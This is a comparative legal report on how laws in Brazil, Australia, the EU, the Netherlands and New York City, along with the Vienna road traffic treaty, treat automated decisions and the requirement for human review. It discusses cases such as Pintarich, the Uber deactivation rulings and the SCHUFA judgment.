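The argument about startups is weak, because Congress's paragraph required the data protection authority to take account of a company's nature and size or the volume of its processing, so the authority could have given startups lighter rules. The cost would also have depended on how many people asked for a review, which the message does not estimate. The argument about credit is stronger. A lender that makes very small loans earns little on each, and a few minutes of a clerk's time could cost more than the profit. But that is a reason for an exception for small loans, which the authority might have been able to provide.

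Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* (2019), published by the federal government's IT company on the day of the vote, says that another machine may do the review as a result. If the loan applicant with a score of 412 asks a Brazilian bank to reconsider, the bank can put the application through a second program, which will give the same answer if it has the same data and cutoff.

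Other parts of Article 20 remained in force. The applicant can ask for information about the criteria behind the decision, though the company may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

Congress had enacted the requirement for human review, but the article took effect only in September 2020, after the deletion, so nobody in Brazil ever had an enforceable right to human review under it.

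### How Australia's deeming clauses work

Australian statutes usually give a power to the holder of an office. Under the Migration Act, for example, the minister grants or refuses a visa. In 2001 the Parliament of Australia kept that wording and added section 495A through the *Migration Legislation Amendment (Electronic Transactions and Methods of Notification) Act 2001*.

The section lets the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions, exercise powers or meet obligations under the main visa provisions. It also provides that the minister "is taken to have" made any decision that such a program makes.

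The minister can also extend the clause to other provisions of the Act by a written determination, which Parliament may disallow. The clause does not cover section 48B, under which the minister may allow someone to apply again for a protection visa after a refusal.

A smaller amendment in the same schedule shows how thoroughly the drafters searched the old text for references to humans. Section 84, on suspending visa processing, had provided that "no official shall take any action" during a suspension. A computer is not an official, so a program could arguably have continued processing visas. The amendment changed the wording to "no act is to be done".

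The legislature also provided for faulty programs. In legal proceedings, an officer may sign a certificate stating whether a program was functioning correctly, and the court accepts the certificate unless there is evidence against it. Legally, a program functions correctly if its results comply with the Act and would have been valid if the minister had reached them without a computer. A program that runs as its programmers intended can therefore fail this test if they misunderstood the law.

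Suppose a program reads an applicant's bank balance of $30,000 as $3,000 and refuses a visa. Legally, the minister has made that decision. Under section 495B, the minister may replace the refusal with a grant if a certificate confirms the malfunction, the provision used to refuse the visa also allows the new decision, and the new decision is more favourable to the applicant. But the minister has no duty to consider doing so, even if the applicant asks. The applicant would otherwise have to use the ordinary routes of review, which treat the refusal as the minister's own.

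The immigration department has automated less than the clause permits. In 2012 it told a senator that it relied on section 495A for SkillSelect, a system that invites skilled workers to apply for visas (Parliament of Australia, *Question taken on notice*, 2012). It has also used computer-assisted processing for more than twenty years, including for decisions to grant student visas (The Koala News, *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*). But the department says a human officer always makes the decision to refuse a visa. The Act does not require this, so the department could change the practice without an amendment.

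### The spread of deeming clauses

Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found 35 pieces of federal legislation that let computers decide for an official, in fields such as social security, patents, customs and child support. A review for *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Attorney-General's Department, 2024) counted 46 instances in primary legislation. Most of the clauses Jobberns and Guihot examined have the same two parts as section 495A, but often lack its provisions on faulty programs.

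The government gave brief reasons for these clauses. In its explanatory memorandum for the 2001 social security clause, it said that a computer program could effectively exercise many of the powers in question. In the memorandum for the Paid Parental Leave Act 2010, it said that deeming the decision to be the departmental secretary's ensures that people can have it reviewed. Jobberns and Guihot think this explanation understates the clause's effect, because the clause also authorises the automation.

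They read the explanatory memoranda and second reading speeches for these clauses and found that most had passed with little or no debate. Thirteen of the bills were omnibus bills, where the clause was a small item among unrelated changes. They did not examine the work of parliamentary committees, where some scrutiny takes place. One committee asked Clare O'Neil, then home affairs minister, for assurances that the government would not completely automate discretionary decisions under new migration rules, according to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*.

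The committee was worried that the Australian social security and family assistance clauses apply to discretionary as well as routine decisions, whereas Germany's section 35a excludes discretion. In 2004, Australia's Administrative Review Council had recommended a limit like Germany's. Under current drafting advice, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), agencies are to consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a clause that covers discretion or evaluative judgment, such as deciding whether someone is a "fit and proper person". This is a procedural check on new clauses and does not limit existing ones.

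The same guidance requires every new clause to name a natural person, by position or title, as ultimately responsible for the decision. It lists the usual choices as the minister, the head of the agency or, where the agency is a separate legal entity, "the entity itself". An agency is not a natural person, so a clause can use one of these choices and still name no human.

Under AustLII's version of the *National Health Act 1953*, the minister may arrange for a computer program to take administrative action for which the minister is responsible, but the departmental secretary controls the program.

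Robodebt is Australia's best-known failure of automated government. From 2016, the scheme spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly across fortnights, compared the result with the income they had reported, and claimed supposed overpayments back from them. A royal commission found the scheme unlawful. Jobberns and Guihot attribute the illegality to the instructions that people had given the system. The scheme did not rely on a deeming clause, which treats a program's decision as the secretary's. Such a clause would not have made the scheme lawful, because the secretary had no power to make an unlawful decision.

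### *Pintarich*: a letter without a decision

A tax dispute shows what can happen without a deeming clause. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. On 8 December an officer typed details into a computer template for bulk letters, and the system produced and sent a letter that the officer had not read. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, by the end of January.

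Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him the interest was still outstanding. It later called the letter a mistake and in 2016 cancelled only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the tax office had no power to do this because it had already decided the matter in 2014.

Pintarich lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much,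 so the letter did not amount to a decision to cancel it.

Justice Kerr, in dissent, thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. He saw no difference between this case and one where an official dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. He thought officials should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what they had been thinking.

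The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and might make people less able to rely on official letters, but considered the circumstances unusual. Kerr doubted that they would stay unusual as agencies automated more of their work. According to The Tax Institute (2018), the High Court refused on 17 October 2018 to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success.

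The majority called its test a general statement that may not apply to every issue, although AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises it as a requirement for any valid decision. The majority was also dealing with an officer who had the case in front of him, not a program designed to decide it. Even so, an agency that automates decisions without a deeming clause now risks a court finding that it made no decision.

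The judgment upheld a requirement for a human decision, which harmed the citizen by letting the tax office go back on a favourable letter that its own system had issued. A deeming clause binds an agency to what its program decides, including mistakes that benefit the citizen. Such a clause might not have helped Pintarich, though, because it covers programs that make decisions, and the tax office could have argued that its template was only used to write letters.

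### The driver in the Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common traffic rules for its member states. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. Article 13 adds that drivers must have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. When manufacturers began to sell cars that could steer and brake by themselves, it was unclear whether a driver who let them do so was complying with these articles.

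The parties to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic added paragraph 5bis to Article 8, with effect from 23 March 2016. The amendment kept the requirement for a driver. Systems that influence how a vehicle is driven now count as compatible with the driver's duty to control the vehicle if they meet the international technical regulations for vehicles. A system that does not meet them still counts as compatible if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty itself requires an override only for systems that do not meet the regulations, although the regulations may also require one.

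Article 34bis, in force since 14 July 2022, went further. The requirement of a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national legislation on how such vehicles may operate. The system must be able to do all the moment-to-moment work of driving, including steering, watching the road and planning manoeuvres.

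The new article let countries permit driverless vehicles without breaching the treaty, but did not require them to. It applies only in the territory of the state whose rules the vehicle meets, so a driverless shuttle that is legal in one country needs a driver again if it crosses into a neighbouring state without similar legislation.

Article 34bis deems the requirement for a driver to be met even when nobody is driving. Its wording resembles that of the Australian clauses, but it lacks their most important part. Section 495A turns a program's decision into the minister's, while Article 34bis does not make the passenger, the owner or the manufacturer the driver. Each country must decide who is responsible for a crash.

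National law can restore the requirement for a human. Germany's 2021 legislation on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not drive and is mostly "on the loop", in the sense used earlier.

### Who is left to answer

Being answerable can mean bearing responsibility for a result, or having to look at the case and being able to change the result. The old requirements usually combined the two, because people complained to the same official who had made the decision. The amendments separated them to different degrees.

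| Change | Who is responsible for a wrong result | Must a person look at the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 | The authority that issued the notice | Not routinely; reported facts or a challenge may require it |
| France, 2018 | The authority | Yes, if the person appeals |
| Brazil, 2018–2019 | The company or authority that decided | No |
| Australia, since 2001 | The minister or another named office | Not under the clause itself |
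| Vienna Convention, 2016 | The driver, under national law | Yes, the driver |
| Vienna Convention, 2022 | Whomever national law names | Only if national law says so |

France kept more of the human role than the other countries did. Its authorities must be able to explain each automated decision, and an algorithm alone cannot decide an appeal. The appeal rule protects only people who appeal, a weakness it shares with Britain's 2025 Act. Germany kept almost as much, because officials still make every decision that involves discretion. The decisions left to automation are those where a human would have contributed least.

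The Australian clauses identify a person most clearly, but that person may know nothing about the case. A minister who is deemed to have made 100,000 visa decisions can answer for them in Parliament, and a court can set any of them aside, but the minister cannot say why a particular applicant succeeded or failed. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human, including bearing liability and correcting errors. A deeming clause preserves the first of these but does little for the second.

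In Brazil the organisation is still responsible for its decision and must carry out a review, but no individual has to take part at any stage. The 2022 amendment to the Vienna Convention left even fewer requirements of this kind in the treaty itself, but that is easier to justify because a traffic treaty can reasonably leave liability to national courts and insurers.

Australia is considering whether to add to its clauses. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework with clear routes to review, and the Attorney-General's Department said in 2024 that the existing clauses would stay in operation while it developed one. In July 2026 the government again listed the framework among its priorities (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill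 on 7 September. She complains on her web page *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the promised framework still does not exist. Her bill would make human oversight and review rights mandatory across federal services, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026).

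## Article 22 before regulators and courts, 2018–2025

The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018 without defining several of Article 22's key terms. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) had already set out the national data protection regulators' agreed interpretation of them. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, the regulators' advisory body under the 1995 directive and the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, finalised the guidelines in February 2018. They do not bind courts, but Dutch judges relied on them in the first major cases.

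The reach of Article 22 depends on four questions, each of which has a narrow and a broad answer.

| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Guidelines of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the article a ban? | No, each person must invoke a right | Yes, even if nobody objects | Broad |
| When is a decision "solely" automated? | When no human takes any part | When no human has real influence on the result | Broad |
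| What is a "decision"? | Only the final act, such as a bank's refusal | Also an earlier step that settles the outcome | Mostly open |
| Which effects count? | Legal effects and close equivalents | Any serious effect on income, choices or opportunities | Narrow in principle, with broad examples |

### The regulators' answers

Paragraph 1 gives people a "right not to be subject to" certain decisions. On the narrow reading, a company may automate its decisions until somebody objects, as Norway had allowed under the 1995 directive. The wording gives this reading some support, as does the article's place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, most of which people have to exercise themselves.

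The Working Party instead read Article 22 as a general prohibition. It pointed to Recital 71, which says automated decisions "should be allowed" in the three excepted cases, implying that they are otherwise forbidden. It also argued that a prohibition protects people even if they take no action. This is most useful to people who don't know that a decision about them was automated, because they wouldn't know to object.

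The Working Party took "solely" to mean no human involvement in the decision process, but it did not count fabricated involvement. If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Bygrave had proposed much the same test in 2000.

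The guidelines also describe a lawful way to avoid Article 22. An organisation that cannot rely on consent, a contract or a law may "significantly" increase human involvement until the process is no longer fully automated. It should record how much the human does, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

The Working Party was less definite about what a "decision" is. In one of its examples, a data broker sells profiles to other companies. A company that uses a profile to make a solely automated decision is responsible under Article 22, but the broker may be responsible too if its own processing "meets the relevant threshold". The Working Party did not specify when that would happen, so the position of credit agencies remained uncertain, much as it had been in 2000. In Germany they could still rely on the 2014 judgment that treated scoring as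 preparation for a decision. In another example, a lender that relies on a score must be able to explain it to the applicant, even if the score came from an agency. The lender can hardly do that if the agency keeps its formula secret.

The Working Party took "similarly" to mean that a decision's effect must be comparable to a legal one, such as losing a contract, a housing benefit or admission to a country. Its examples are fairly generous, though, and include decisions about credit, health services, jobs and university places. Most targeted advertising does not qualify, but repeatedly showing high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might, and so might a personalised price high enough to exclude the customer. Cutting a customer's credit card limit because of the habits of neighbours who use the same shops might also qualify.

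In its guidelines, the Working Party also addressed the dispute over whether Article 22 still requires an evaluation of the person. It took the view that automated decisions can be made with or without profiling. For example, a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence need not involve a profile.

### Uber's deactivations in three judgments

The ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola use software to match drivers with passengers, set fares and look for fraud. A group of London drivers, backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, took both companies to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Some were contesting the loss of their accounts, while others wanted data that would help prove they were employees.

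The drivers also wanted to know how the software worked. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision covered by Article 22. The drivers therefore needed to show that Article 22 applied to them.

Judges in Amsterdam ruled on deactivations three times in just over two years.

| Date | Court | Were the deactivations solely automated? | Basis for the finding |
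|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | District court | Yes | Uber did not appear |
| March 2021 | District court | No | The drivers did not contest Uber's account |
| April 2023 | Court of appeal | Yes | Uber could not prove that its review had substance |

In the February case, the court issued a default judgment that six drivers' dismissals were "based solely on automated processing", ordered their reinstatement and awarded €150,000 in fines and compensation, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). Uber said it had learned of the case only in April because the union's lawyers had not followed the proper procedure. The court ruled without hearing Uber's defence, so the judgment is poor evidence of what Uber's staff did.

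In March, Uber did defend itself in a case brought by other drivers. It said a specialised team investigated each fraud signal using internal protocols and its own experience. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

The reason was partly procedural. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) points out that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description. The paper nevertheless considers the case "clear-cut" because a team had made the decisions. That conclusion was too quick, since two employees can approve a computer's result without thinking as easily as one can.

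The court of appeal reversed the finding on 4 April 2023. Uber told the court that the team, based in Kraków, had investigated every case by hand. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and decided their cases based on the conversation. Nobody had spoken to the drivers in this case or heard their side. The taxi trade publication TaxiPoint reported that Uber had also not established the reviewers' qualifications.

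The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by the barrister Turner, 2023). WageIndicator's summary ends with the opposite result, which conflicts with both its own account of the reasoning and Turner's.

The appeal judges asked for better evidence than the district court did, but they did not read "solely" more broadly, since both courts asked whether the human involvement was meaningful. This fits the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate compliance. A job description and a two-person rule show what reviewers are supposed to do. To show that a review could change the result, Uber would have needed something like a record that the team had cleared 40 of 200 flagged drivers after hearing from them.

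### Which effects on drivers were significant

The appeal judges took a broader view of effects than the district court had. In 2021 the district court held that Uber's drivers had not adequately explained why automatic ride matching affected them significantly. It reached a similar conclusion about Ola's systems for assigning trips, profiling drivers' earnings and detecting irregularities, although it accepted that the systems had some influence on drivers' behaviour.

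The district court treated Ola's automatic penalties differently. When Ola's software classified a ride as invalid, it deducted money from the driver. The court found the deduction significant because it affected the driver's rights under the contract, and ordered Ola to reveal the main criteria and their role in the decision. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a European court had enforced such a right to an explanation under the GDPR.

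On appeal, the drivers won access to information about most of the remaining systems. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) lists ride matching, fare calculation and fraud probability scores among them, although the court refused one driver's request. Ola also had to explain its earnings profiles. The broader view is more convincing because a driver's income depends on thousands of ride assignments, even though each one changes little.

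In the same judgments, the court of appeal also held that the right to information about a system's logic applies only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It acknowledged that the Dutch text of Article 15 could also cover partly automated decisions, but preferred its reading of the English and French versions.

Metikoš objects that those versions are ambiguous too, because they guarantee the information "at least in those cases". The Austrian regulator granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš considers the Dutch reading understandable, but it leaves a driver with no explanation under this provision if an employee makes the final decision with crucial help from an algorithm. A company can therefore avoid both the prohibition and the duty to explain by adding a competent reviewer.

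Uber and Ola also argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, since the companies could disclose part of the information. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal court's order and owed €584,000 in accumulated daily penalties, according to Eurofound (2023), the EU agency for research on working conditions.

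### The Dutch regulator's fine of 2026

The French data protection authority, CNIL, received a separate complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint passed to the Dutch authority, which fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Among GDPR penalties, only Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023 was larger.

The fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of them. It considered even a temporary deactivation significant, because a driver who cannot take rides earns nothing.

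Uber is appealing the fine, which it considers disproportionate. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. In 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That figure covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, so it understates how many people the practices affected.

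The decision imposes a very large fine for breaking Article 22, but it does little to clarify what "solely" means. A decision in which no human took part is solely automated on any reading. The fine did not cover the Kraków team's work on permanent deactivations for fraud, where the definition mattered.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

Uber both ran the software and closed the accounts, whereas in consumer credit an agency calculates a score and a different company refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

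A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

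Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The Court divided paragraph 1 into three conditions and found that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them.

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but paragraph 1 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects. Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the concept is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
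2. **It must be solely automated.** SCHUFA's activity was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question described the score as an automatically produced value.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. The score therefore affected the applicant at least significantly.

The Court examined automation at the agency and effects at the bank, so a bank clerk who reviews the application does not make the agency's score any less automated. The clerk's work matters under the third condition, because a bank whose staff often lend to people with low scores may not be drawing "strongly" on the score.

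The Court then explained why the narrow reading would leave a gap in protection. If scoring were only preparation, SCHUFA would make no automated decision and would not have to explain the logic of its scoring to the applicant. The bank might be making such a decision and owe the applicant an explanation, but it generally doesn't have the information needed to give one. Article 22's exceptions and safeguards would also not apply to SCHUFA's scoring, even if the score determined the result.

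In the same judgment, the Court agreed with the regulators that paragraph 1 is a prohibition in principle, which applies without anyone having to invoke it. An agency whose clients draw strongly on its scores therefore breaks the law unless it can rely on consent, a contract or a statute.

Section 31 of Germany's data protection law was the statute that might permit SCHUFA's scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it did, because the section regulates the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice left the question to the German judges, but warned that SCHUFA would be violating Article 22's prohibition if section 31 was incompatible with EU law.

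The Court also interpreted the exception for decisions authorised by law more strictly than its wording requires. Paragraph 2 says such a law must contain "suitable measures" but does not list any. The Court held that these include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to challenge the decision.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court did not say how much influence a score must have for a bank's reliance on it to count as strong. It used the phrase "determining role", and the facts it received were extreme, since a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A score that accounts for half of the refusals would be much harder to classify.

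Suppose an agency sends two banks the same score of 412. The first bank refuses everyone below 450, so the agency has made a decision under Article 22. At the second, staff read the files of low-scoring applicants and lend to one in three of them, so the agency may have supplied only evidence. The agency does the same calculation in both cases, and would need to know its clients' lending practices to work out its own obligations.

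The Court's reading comes close to the phrase "solely or predominantly", which the European Parliament wanted in 2014 and the final GDPR omitted. A loan decision can now involve a breach of Article 22 even when a human takes part, if an outside score dominates it. But the Court still required the scoring stage to be solely automated. Its reasoning also assumed three parties: the applicant, the bank and a separate scoring company. A bank that calculates its own scores can explain them, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court does not arise in the same way, and it is less clear whether an internal score counts as a separate decision.

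The judgment nevertheless goes further than the 2018 guidelines. In one of the Working Party's examples, a loan decision fell outside Article 22 if a human made it based on an automatically generated profile. After SCHUFA, the profile may itself count as the decision if the human nearly always follows it.

### Filters that act before any human sees a case

Many organisations use software to sort people first, then have staff examine only some of them. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, British scholars of technology and law, call this multi-stage profiling in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). They argue that Article 22 is hard to apply to it because the automated and human stages can affect different people in different ways.

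Suppose an employer receives 20,000 applications. Software rejects 19,000, and recruiters carefully read the other 1,000 before hiring 50 people. The employer can truthfully say that humans chose everyone it hired, even though no human was involved in the 19,000 rejections. A court that assessed the hiring process as a whole could overlook those rejections because of the recruiters' later work.

The Working Party considered a similar case, a business that uses software to shortlist from tens of thousands of applicants. It treated the filtering as automated decision-making that might be necessary for entering into a contract. On that view, Article 22 applies to the filter, and rejected applicants can ask for a human to intervene. The employer must also show that no less intrusive method would work. The Working Party focused on how each rejected applicant is treated. This seems the better approach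 because the rule protects individuals, and a careful review of one person's application does not help the others.

The decision is harder to identify when software ranks people without rejecting anyone. A recruiter might read only the first 200 names, so the person in 900th place never gets an interview, without being rejected by the software or considered by a human. The SCHUFA judgment helps because a ranking that almost always determines who gets an interview looks much like a score that almost always determines who gets a loan, but the Court has not applied that reasoning to rankings.

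Binns and Veale also ask whether a decision's significance depends on its possible effects on a person or only on its actual effects. A benefits office might let software approve simple claims immediately and send the rest to officials. Officials then make every refusal, and every fully automated outcome is favourable. Article 22 may not apply to these approvals if only actual effects count. But if possible effects count, the software made a significant decision about every claimant, including those whose claims it sent to officials and who may wait weeks longer for their money.

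An early automated stage can also limit what a conscientious human can do later. A mortgage adviser might spend an hour with a customer after software has removed the cheapest loan from the adviser's list. The adviser has the information, time and authority to consider every loan on the list, but cannot offer the missing one. Under a test that covers only the final conversation, the human involvement would count as meaningful, even though the earlier removal cost the customer money.

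Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear and consistent answers for many realistic processes. Two years later, the SCHUFA judgment partly resolved that doubt by allowing an early stage to count as a decision in its own right. This approach works best where the early stage produces one number about one person and a later stage nearly always follows it. The benefits office does not fit that pattern, because its officials may decide the difficult claims with great care.

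### What an explanation must contain

If an agency's score is a decision, the agency owes the person an explanation of its logic. The Court of Justice clarified this duty on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK had a good credit score, so the refusal made little sense to her.

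CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* summarises the judgment as requiring the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the agency used and how. Handing over a formula is neither required nor sufficient, because few people could learn anything from it. The Court suggested that an agency might instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

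A useful answer for the applicant with a score of 412 might be that, without two late payments last year, the score would have been 457, above the bank's threshold of 450. The applicant could then check whether the payments were late. A general statement that the agency considers income and past payments would not be enough.

This right is broader than the one the regulators described in 2018. The Working Party thought that Article 15 entitled people to general information, such as the factors in a decision and their aggregate weight, "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release for the judgment, states that people are entitled to an explanation of how the decision about them was taken. The Court thus found in the binding text a right that Wachter and colleagues had argued was missing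 from it.

A company can no longer automatically refuse to give an explanation on the grounds that it would reveal a trade secret. If the company believes it would, it must submit the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The customer may still not see all of the information.

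### How far the courts reversed the narrowing

The clearest reversal concerns the German rule of 2014. Scoring no longer counts as mere preparation where lenders draw strongly on the score. An agency can still keep its formula secret, but it must now explain the result and let an authority examine its reasons for withholding anything. In this report's terms, both changes tightened the human-decision requirement, though the text of Article 22 stayed the same.

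The broad reading of Article 22 as a prohibition has prevailed, ending the uncertainty left by the different Belgian and Norwegian approaches. The courts have done less to settle what a human reviewer must do. The Amsterdam appeal court rejected a review that Uber could not substantiate, but its judgment does not bind courts in other countries. Neither SCHUFA nor Dun & Bradstreet Austria decided how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. An organisation whose staff actually examine each case can still keep its decisions outside Article 22, as the regulators accepted in 2018.

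An applicant refused a loan because of a credit agency's score can now have rights against the agency itself. The agency needs a legal basis for making the decision, must give the applicant a way to reach a human, and must explain the score. But to use these rights, the applicant may have to prove that the bank almost always follows such scores, and the evidence for that is in the bank's records.

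## American civil rules that apply only when a human is replaced, 2021–2026

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. Cities, states and the White House have written separate rules on automated decisions in civil life. Many of these rules impose duties, such as an audit or a notice, on anyone who uses a certain kind of tool, but don't require a human to make the decision. They define the tool by how far it displaces human judgment, so a business that keeps people sufficiently involved owes none of the duties.

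These rules do not strictly require a human decision, because a business may automate completely if it performs the duties they impose. It can avoid those duties by involving a human, as it can under European law that applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The definition of replacing a human therefore determines how much a person must do for the business to be exempt. If glancing at a score is enough, the rule rewards the superficial involvement that Green warned about.

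### New York City defines "substantially assist"

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Under the New York City Administrative Code (2021), the law applies only if the software issues a score, classification or recommendation that serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. The law does not require employers to offer a human alternative or to stop using software that the audit shows to be biased, though other laws may forbid its use.

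The statute does not define "substantially assist". Its exclusions suggest a broad meaning, since they cover tools such as spam filters and calculators that do not even "support" a decision and have no material effect on people. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gave the phrase a narrower meaning. Software now substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer

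- relies on its output alone, with no other factors,
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human's decision.

This narrow reading can produce odd results. The law applies if an employer gives a score 20 per cent of the weight and each of eight other criteria 10 per cent, but not if the score gets 49 per cent and an interview 51 per cent. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, raised examples like these and asked how the city expected employers to account reliably for such weights.

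The department's first draft, from September 2022, also covered employers that used a score to "modify" a conclusion. The second draft dropped that word, and the department explained only that it wanted "greater focus". If a recruiter ranked a candidate third after reading her application, then moved her to sixth because of her score, the first draft would clearly have covered that use of the score. The final rule covers it only if moving her down counts as overruling the recruiter's earlier conclusion, or if the score outweighed everything else.

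Business groups wanted a still narrower rule. In its *Feedback Letter to NYC DCWP* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the city to delete the conditions about weight and overruling, so that the rule would cover only exclusive reliance on a score. It argued that software lets employers consider more résumés during a labour shortage and helps them avoid unconscious bias. In a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, about 29 per post. It said it could not process them without data analytics and objected to the ten-day notice period.

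Another commenter on the same page made the more fundamental objection that in ordinary hiring a person scans a CV for ten seconds and follows a hunch, which is inaccurate, biased and impossible to audit. This is a serious argument against the law's design, because an employer can escape the audit by giving more weight to human judgments, which need no audit.

Critics on the other side thought the definition would exempt most employers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), a civil liberties group, warned that an employer could call a score a "recommendation" even if staff approved it without thinking or hesitated to contradict it. It wanted the law to cover any tool whose output was an important or significant factor in a decision. Data & Society pointed out that humans usually make the final choice, but from a pool that software has already filtered, sorted or scored. It suspected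 that very few employers had a system that met the definition.

The final rule partly addresses these criticisms. It gives the example of an employer that needs an audit for software that only screens résumés early in the process, even though humans make the final choice. The city also rejected the deletions the Chamber proposed, and its last revision widened the range of AI techniques that the law covers. But an employer whose software ranks candidates without rejecting anyone can still avoid the audit requirement if recruiters say they gave more weight to something else, and outsiders have no way to check this.

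### Few audits, and no way to count violations

About five months after enforcement began in July 2023, 155 students acting as job seekers looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3 per cent). Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call the absence of these documents "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. The employer may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the definition, or may have put its audit where nobody could find it.

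Two employers can use identical software but have different duties because their recruiters give its score different weights. An employer also has a financial reason to decide that it is exempt. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one violation, while a published audit could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs much more.

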